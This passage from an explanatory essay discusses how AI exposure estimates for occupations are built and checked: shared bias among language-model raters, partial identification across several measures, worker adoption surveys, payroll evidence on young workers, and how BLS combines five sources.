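None of these intervals allows for shared bias, because an error common to all nine models doesn't affect how well they agree. Percentile ranks remove an error that raises every score equally, but not one that affects some activities more than others. If every model overrates AI at problem-solving but not at packing, jobs with a lot of problem-solving move up in all nine rankings.

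Henseke and colleagues have one piece of evidence against an error peculiar to language models. Their index correlates at 0.758 with Eloundou and colleagues' human ratings and at 0.753 with GPT-4's. If language models shared a strong misconception that people didn't, the correlation with GPT-4's ratings should be clearly higher. The comparison can't detect a misconception that people and models share.

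Some methods are meant to work without any human labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) shows how to estimate raters' error rates from the pattern of their agreement. This works if the raters' errors are independent, or if researchers can measure whatever causes the shared errors. Suppose each rater is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not a task is exposed. If their errors are independent, two raters will agree on 68 percent of tasks. If they instead agree on 90 percent because they make the same mistakes, a calculation that assumes independence will overestimate each rater's accuracy at about 95 percent. Language models trained on much the same text are unlikely to make independent errors.

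Without outside evidence, a team can only choose a plausible size for the bias and show its effect. If bias could shift the panel's 32 percent by up to 10 points in either direction, the range widens from 28–36 percent to 18–46 percent.

### Partial identification with several measures

A range like that is an example of partial identification, where even unlimited data would only narrow a quantity to an interval. The width of that interval depends on the assumptions. The 6 to 91 percent range for a survey with a 15 percent response rate was another example.

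In *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, Ogut and Yin (2026) apply the idea to studies that relate exposure to employment. They treat each exposure measure as a distorted reading of an unobserved true exposure. Random noise in a measure weakens its apparent link with employment. If true exposure has a variance of 1 and a measure adds noise with a variance of 0.25, the effect estimated by regressing on that measure is only 1/1.25, or 80 percent, of the true effect.

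Two measures with unrelated noise can recover the rest, because unrelated noise doesn't make them move together:

effect² = cov(outcome, measure 1) × cov(outcome, measure 2) / cov(measure 1, measure 2)

Here cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two things move together. The sign of the effect comes from the data.

Measures can also bend the scale, for example by squeezing high scores together. With at least four measures, Ogut and Yin can estimate how much each one bends the scale relative to the others. They then calculate the interval of effects compatible with that much bending.

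Ogut and Yin tried six measures on 8.88 million observations of American workers from 2015 to 2024. Four were ratings by language models, one was the ability-based index of Felten, Raj and Seamans, and one was Webb's measure, which compares task descriptions with the text of AI patents. Five of the measures gave an estimated change in employment after 2022 between −0.262 and −0.197, while Webb's gave +0.023, which is close to zero. Ogut and Yin describe this as an elevenfold difference, which is true but makes the disagreement sound more general than it is. Webb's measure is also almost unrelated to the other five, and a rule that didn't use the employment results excluded it as a measure of something else.

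The remaining five give a combined estimate of −0.239. Bending of the scale changes that by only 1.23 percent in either direction, for a range of −0.242 to −0.236. Including sampling error widens the interval to between −0.419 and −0.064.

The very narrow first range covers only one kind of uncertainty, and two other kinds are much larger. When Ogut and Yin left out 2020 and 2021, the estimate changed to +0.042 (standard error 0.114), so the negative effect depends on including the pandemic years. They therefore present the exercise as a way to reconcile measures and do not claim that AI reduced employment.

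The other uncertainty is shared error. If 0.15 of the noise variance in the earlier example were common to both measures, the formula would recover 93 percent of the true effect, and the shortfall would be undetectable from the data. Ogut and Yin removed what the four language models' ratings had in common and found that the remaining correlations were below 0.1. But this removes any error common to all four along with the true exposure, so the check can't detect shared error. As they acknowledge, bending that affects every measure equally is undetectable for the same reason.

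### What to publish beside the figure

Readers need to see some of the working behind a final percentage to judge it. The right-hand column uses the example in which a model labelled 10,000 tasks, a panel labelled 200 and the team ran 100 trials.

| What to publish | In the example |
|---|---|
| The definition behind a yes | AI at least halves the time, with no loss of quality |
| How the team chose the items | 200 tasks drawn at random from the 10,000; the 100 trial tasks chosen separately |
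| The figure before and after each correction | 40% from the model, 32% after the panel's labels, 21% after the trials |
| The interval and the errors it covers | 11–32%, for sampling and for the estimated error rates |
| How many occupations the items come from | If few, an interval that resamples whole occupations |
| Results for other raters and definitions | One figure for each language model, and one for a 25% time saving |
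| An allowance for shared bias | The range if the trials misjudge the savings by a stated amount |
| Labels, prompts, model versions and dates | Enough for another team to repeat the work on newer systems |

Some choices have no correct answer, such as how much credit to give a task for software that nobody has built. Mouchel and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the results under the alternatives and re-estimating them as systems change. A journalist limited to one line could still write that about a fifth of tasks are exposed, and probably between a tenth and a third.

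## Checking the estimates against what happened

A margin of error shows how much an exposure figure could have changed with a different sample or different raters. To find out whether the figure was right, researchers have to compare it with what AI systems, workers and employers actually did.

When a panel labels the exhibit clerk's loan letters as exposed, it means AI could halve the time they take. The most direct test is to have AI write some loan letters and ask museum registrars whether they would send them. Researchers can also ask clerks whether they use AI for letters, or wait to see whether museums employ fewer clerks or pay them less. Employment and pay are the furthest from what the panel judged. AI may write excellent letters that a museum's lawyers won't let anyone send, and clerks who write faster may arrange more loans, so changes in employment don't show whether the label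 was right.

### Can AI do the tasks?

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT's FutureTech research group had experienced workers judge AI's output. They used GPT-4 to pick out the 11,768 of 18,786 O\*NET tasks on which a language model might save at least 10 percent of the time. GPT-5 then wrote short examples of these tasks, and 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them. US workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation confirmed that an example was realistic, then rated five answers without being told that AI had written them. The workers used the scale from Lyu and Thompson's study, where a score of 7 or more out of 9 means the answer is usable without edits.

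Mertens and colleagues published a first version in April 2026 and a much larger one in July.

| | First version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Over 17,000 | 60,845 |
| Tasks | Over 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Yearly rise in success, best models | 8–11 points | 7.9–10 points |
| Time for the feasible task length to double | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |
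| Projected success on most tasks | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

The average success rate and its yearly rise hardly changed as the data grew, which is a good sign. The doubling time changed a lot because success depends only weakly on how long a task takes. A task ten times as long has a success rate 6.6 points lower, so a small general improvement makes much longer tasks feasible at the same success rate. The researchers therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate. They treat their projections as an upper bound because they assume progress continues at the pace of 2024 and 2025.

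This method has a clear advantage over panel judgment because the workers had the model's text in front of them, while Eloundou and colleagues' labellers had to imagine it. The researchers could also compare older and newer models without asking anyone for an opinion about AI progress. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60 percent in spring 2024 to over 70 percent in summer 2025. If a panel raised its exposure estimate by 10 points over the same period, nobody could tell how much of the change came from better AI and how much from panelists reading news about AI.

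The 60 percent can't be compared directly with an exposure share, because a draft letter that needs ten minutes of editing fails this test but may still halve the clerk's time. The study also tested only tasks that GPT-4 had classified as suitable for AI, so it can reveal tasks that GPT-4 wrongly included but not those it wrongly ruled out.

Success rates by job family run from 49.8 percent for legal work to 69 percent for installation, maintenance and repair, with computing at 55.6 percent. The repair figure leaves out all purely physical work, so it doesn't show that repairers are more exposed than programmers. An exposure score depends on how many of a job's tasks AI can help with as well as on how well it does them.

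The examples were also tidier than real work. They contained all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words, without opening files or asking a colleague. In a real job, finding out what insurance the other museum has may take longer than writing the loan letter. And online workers aren't always careful. Mertens and colleagues discarded and replaced about 43 percent of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausible task times.

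### Do workers use it?

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of US workers in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026 for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis working paper. Each worker saw the ten most important tasks of their occupation, ticked the ones they regularly did, and then marked which of those they used generative AI for.

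Exposure scores explain 5 to 53 percent of the variation in use across occupations, depending on the score, and 7 to 44 percent across tasks. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025, revised November 2026) used the same survey in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* to compare scores across 141 occupations. The version of Eloundou and colleagues' scores that counts software-dependent tasks in full had a correlation of 0.73 with use. This is a respectable result for a measure that started with a few annotators and GPT-4 in 2023, but it leaves almost half the variation unexplained.

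Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than their scores suggest, and Bick and colleagues think that modest technical skills and data privacy rules may be holding them back. Workers in jobs with a lot of autonomy use it more than expected. Low use in a high-scoring job is only weak evidence against the score, since AI may be able to do things that workers haven't tried using it for. High use in a low-scoring job is stronger evidence, because people seldom keep using a tool that doesn't help.

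In most of the occupations and tasks where people use AI, fewer than half of workers use it. Every exhibit clerk gets the same score, so the score can't explain why one clerk uses AI for loan letters and another doesn't.

Evidence from other countries is similar. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that 51.8 percent of Korean workers used generative AI for work, and that use was higher in occupations that scored higher on an index built with Felten and colleagues' method. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) notes that use in European workplaces varies widely between occupations with similar exposure.

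AI companies' chat logs offer another way to measure use, with far more data than any survey. In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft scored occupations by how people use the company's Copilot assistant. These scores correlated at 0.73 with earlier exposure predictions, though the predictions appear to have been too low for proofreaders and software developers.

Chat logs are a shaky standard for judging an expert panel, partly because they usually don't record the user's job. More than 15 percent of the ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI classified fell under "Edit written materials or documents," a task that O\*NET lists only for occupations employing 2.4 percent of workers. Most of those users were probably editing as part of some other task, such as preparing a report. Bick and colleagues also compared task-level use in their survey with logs from Claude, ChatGPT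 and Copilot, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4.

### Frey and Osborne's scores and later employment

Coelli and Borland criticised Frey and Osborne's labels. They also compared the scores with changes in employment in 701 US occupations from 2013 to 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4 percent in the high-risk occupations and 10.9 percent in the others. The gap of 3.5 percentage points has a standard error of 2.4, so it could be due to chance.

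The exact probabilities predicted employment growth somewhat better than the high-risk category did. Employment in an occupation with a probability of 1 grew 6.6 percentage points less than in one with a probability of 0, with a standard error of 2.4. However, economists could already predict this more simply by dividing jobs into routine and non-routine, and manual and mental. Employment in routine mental jobs, such as clerical work, grew by about 1 percent, while employment in the other three groups grew by 11 to 12 percent. Once Coelli and Borland allowed for these groups, the 6.6-point gap shrank to 2.7 points, with a standard error of 2.9, so it could not be distinguished from zero. Over the longer period from 2010 to 2018, the relationship changed sign, but it was also too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

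So there is no clear evidence that the Oxford labels added predictive value to a classification from 2003. This fits the suspicion that the labellers were applying the familiar theory about routine work. But the margin of error is wide, so the scores could have had some extra predictive value that five years of data didn't reveal.

One objection to this test is that five years is too short. Frey and Osborne gave only a rough horizon of a decade or two for what computers could potentially replace. They didn't date any single occupation or estimate how many jobs would actually be lost, so citing the 7.4 percent growth as proof that the 47 percent figure was wrong misreads their claim. The objection is weaker against a test of the ranking, because Frey and Osborne also wrote that high-probability occupations were likely to be replaced "relatively soon." If so, employment in those occupations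 should have started to lag behind, and by more than the routine-work theory already predicted. The vague horizon also makes the claim less useful to a government deciding what training to fund.

Frey and Osborne's scores put personal care aides at high risk of automation, but the number of aides rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million in five years. This growth doesn't refute the score, because an ageing population could have caused it even if machines had taken over some of the work. It does show how misleading the score would have been as career advice.

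### Young workers in exposed jobs

Researchers can look for effects from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and sorts occupations into five groups by GPT-4's exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues. By June 2026, employment had grown by about 6 percent across these firms and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group, so there was no mass displacement.

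Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap. Young workers fell behind mainly because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left or lost their jobs.

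Earlier versions of the study gave 13 and then 16 percent, but comparing these figures directly with 19 percent exaggerates the trend because they came from a regression that adjusted for changes affecting whole firms. By the simpler measure, the gap widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.

Remote work is the main rival explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that beginners are harder to supervise and train when people work from home, so firms prefer to hire experienced workers. They analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in four countries up to 2025. As in Henseke and colleagues' British data, the jobs that people can do from home tend to be the ones exposed to AI, and the correlation between the two rankings in Lambert and Schindler's data is 0.77. In separate models, an increase of two standard deviations in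 either remote-work potential or AI exposure predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. With both measures in the same model, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect was often indistinguishable from zero.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues included Lambert and Schindler's remote-work measure in their analysis and got a different result. The table compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed groups at firms with records since 2018.

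| What the estimate allows for | Difference in growth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| Both of these and interest rates | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

Controlling for remote work makes little difference here, but controlling for education halves the gap. Education could be a rival explanation if demand for graduates fell for some other reason. But if AI is best at textbook knowledge, education could also be part of how AI has its effect, and controlling for it would remove some of what the researchers want to measure. The two teams also studied different outcomes. The junior share of new hires can fall because firms hire additional senior people, even if they hire just as many beginners.

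The payroll study has other weaknesses, which its authors point out. Some of the divergence between more and less exposed jobs began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, finds most of the difference between ADP and the surveys in education, health care and public administration.

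Dominski and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the nationally representative Current Population Survey. They had language models rate what AI could do at four stages, from before chatbots to AI agents, and compared occupations by how much their exposure to AI had risen. Over the three years to the first half of 2026, each additional standard deviation of increase in exposure was associated with a fall of about 8 percent in the number of workers under 30. They found no such pattern from 2017 to 2022. The result barely changed when they controlled for the change in remote work since 2023, but it shrank by up to half when they also controlled for the level of remote work.

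The decline was mostly among young people without a degree, in office and customer service jobs. This makes it harder to attribute the decline to a general slump in demand for graduates. Programmers and other technical workers, whose exposure rose the most, accounted for little of it.

For workers of all ages, the estimated change in employment was −1.9 percent, which can't be distinguished from zero. An earlier version of the same paper had found a clear decline, which *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) cites as a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points for every 10 points of exposure. The current version uses different exposure scores and covers a different period. Evidently, tests against outcomes can depend on the choice of method as much as the exposure estimates do.

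Studies of people who use AI have found smaller effects. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, by Humlum and Vestergaard, linked surveys of AI use in Denmark to official records and ruled out effects on earnings or hours of more than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Small Labor Market Effects*, reports that this also holds for early-career jobs. Employers did change how they divided up the work, with new tasks such as checking AI output. Comparing employed workers could miss the effect on people whom firms never hired, though comparing workplaces should catch some of it. The Danish results also end well before the American gap was widest.

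Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculate in Liberty Street Economics that remote work can explain 64 percent of the rise in unemployment among young graduates between 2017–19 and 2022–24. This estimate also covers a period when few firms had reorganised around AI.

These studies make it fairly likely that US employers have been hiring fewer young people in exposed jobs, but they don't establish how much of the decline AI caused. The 0.77 correlation with remote work is a bigger problem for the exposure scores, because ranking jobs by whether people can do them from home would have picked out many of the same occupations without a panel of AI experts.

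The tests of use and employment, like the AUC of Frey and Osborne's classifier, provide almost no evidence of whether the scores are too high or too low overall. If the 2023 scores were twice as high as they should have been, the payroll study would still have found a gap of 19 percent, because it sorts occupations only by rank. Of the comparisons here, only the tests of AI's output help check the overall level of the scores, and those tests use a different definition of success.

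### How the Bureau of Labor Statistics combines five sources

BLS advises people on careers and can't wait for these disputes to end, so it combined five sources for the exposure categories it published in August 2026. Three are judgments of what AI could do, namely Felten and colleagues' ability scores, Eloundou and colleagues' task scores, and scores that Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues produced with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other two are estimates of actual AI use based on Claude and Copilot logs.

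These sources measure such different things that their scores can't be averaged directly. BLS therefore replaces each score with a percentile rank, the share of occupations that score lower in the same source. It takes the median rank across the three judgment sources and, separately, across the two usage sources. A clustering algorithm then sorts occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure based on these two medians. Some sources don't cover every occupation, so BLS estimates 211 of the 4,155 ranks from the other sources and the occupation's broad group.

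Suppose the exhibit clerk ranks at 0.35 in Felten and colleagues' scores, 0.60 in Eloundou and colleagues' and 0.64 in Eisfeldt and colleagues'. The median is 0.60, and it would still be 0.60 if the first rank were 0.05. Using the median protects the result against one odd source, but it also means that two sources that agree can determine the result regardless of the third. The two that agree here have a common origin, because Eisfeldt and colleagues applied Eloundou and colleagues' rubric with a different model. The Claude measure also uses Eloundou and colleagues' ratings to decide which tasks to count, so their work affects three of the five sources. All five rely on O\*NET as well. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) points out about two of these measures that agreement between scores that share O\*NET isn't agreement between independent sources.

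Converting the scores to ranks also makes BLS's categories purely relative. The ranks don't show whether an occupation in the middle has a tenth or half of its tasks exposed. Leaving out the absolute level of exposure is sensible, given how much it varies between raters, but it means that no occupation would change category if AI became able to do twice as much of every job.

### When judgments go out of date

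All three judgment sources assume the AI of mid-2023 or earlier. The Remote Labor Index can help track AI's progress since then because researchers can repeat the test with each new system. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. This result is a baseline for comparing later agents and doesn't show how well today's agents perform.

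Lund and colleagues use a different measure of how outdated the 2023 scores are. They find a 26 percent rise since GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. That figure can't be used to correct old exposure scores, because a point on the index doesn't correspond to any particular number of tasks.

Rating the same tasks for successive stages of AI is more useful for that purpose. In Dominski and colleagues' ratings, the share of tasks scoring at least 50 out of 100 rose from 8 percent for the first chatbots to 41 percent for AI agents. Any headline based on such a threshold would have been badly out of date within three years.

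Rankings seem to stay accurate for longer than percentages. Eloundou and colleagues' scores from 2023 had a correlation of 0.73 with workers' use of AI in 2025 and 2026, while Dominski and colleagues' new scores for AI agents reached only 0.57. The rise in Dominski and colleagues' scores since before chatbots had a correlation of 0.71, about the same as the 2023 scores. The raters and questions differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age, but it suggests that BLS loses less by using old sources for relative categories than it would for a percentage. Old rankings are least reliable where one AI ability has improved much faster than the rest. BLS warns that most of its sources leave out image and video generation, and sources focused on text may also rank the clerk's inspection of objects too low if AI has become good at spotting damage in photographs.

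How soon a panel needs to be asked again therefore depends on what the estimate is for. In Mertens and colleagues' data, success rates rose by 8 to 10 points a year. If the exposed share of tasks rises about as fast, an estimate with a 5-point margin of error is out of date after six to eight months. If the estimates are used only for ranking, the panel doesn't need to be asked again until a new kind of system reaches the workplace. Dominski and colleagues date the wide use of chatbots at work to March 2023, of reasoning models to January 2025 and of agents to January 2026, so a panel from mid-2023 predates two of these changes.

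A small repeat survey can show whether a full one is worth the cost. Suppose the panel relabels 100 random tasks a year later, and 12 change from unexposed to exposed while 2 change the other way. The exposed share has risen by 10 points, with a standard error of √(14 − 10²/100) / 100, or 3.6 points, which is enough to justify relabelling the rest. If 7 tasks had become exposed and 5 had become unexposed, the rise would be 2 points with a standard error of 3.5, and the team could keep the old labels for now.

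Some of a panel's judgments go out of date faster than others. A museum registrar's account of what an inspection involves may hold for a decade, while a researcher's view of what AI can see in a photograph may be outdated within a year. If the team records the two judgments separately, as the OECD does with job requirements and AI capabilities, it can go back to the AI researchers every year and to the registrar only when the job changes. Jobs do change, though, and Lund and colleagues count twelve updates to O\*NET since 2023 that added, dropped or re-rated tasks.
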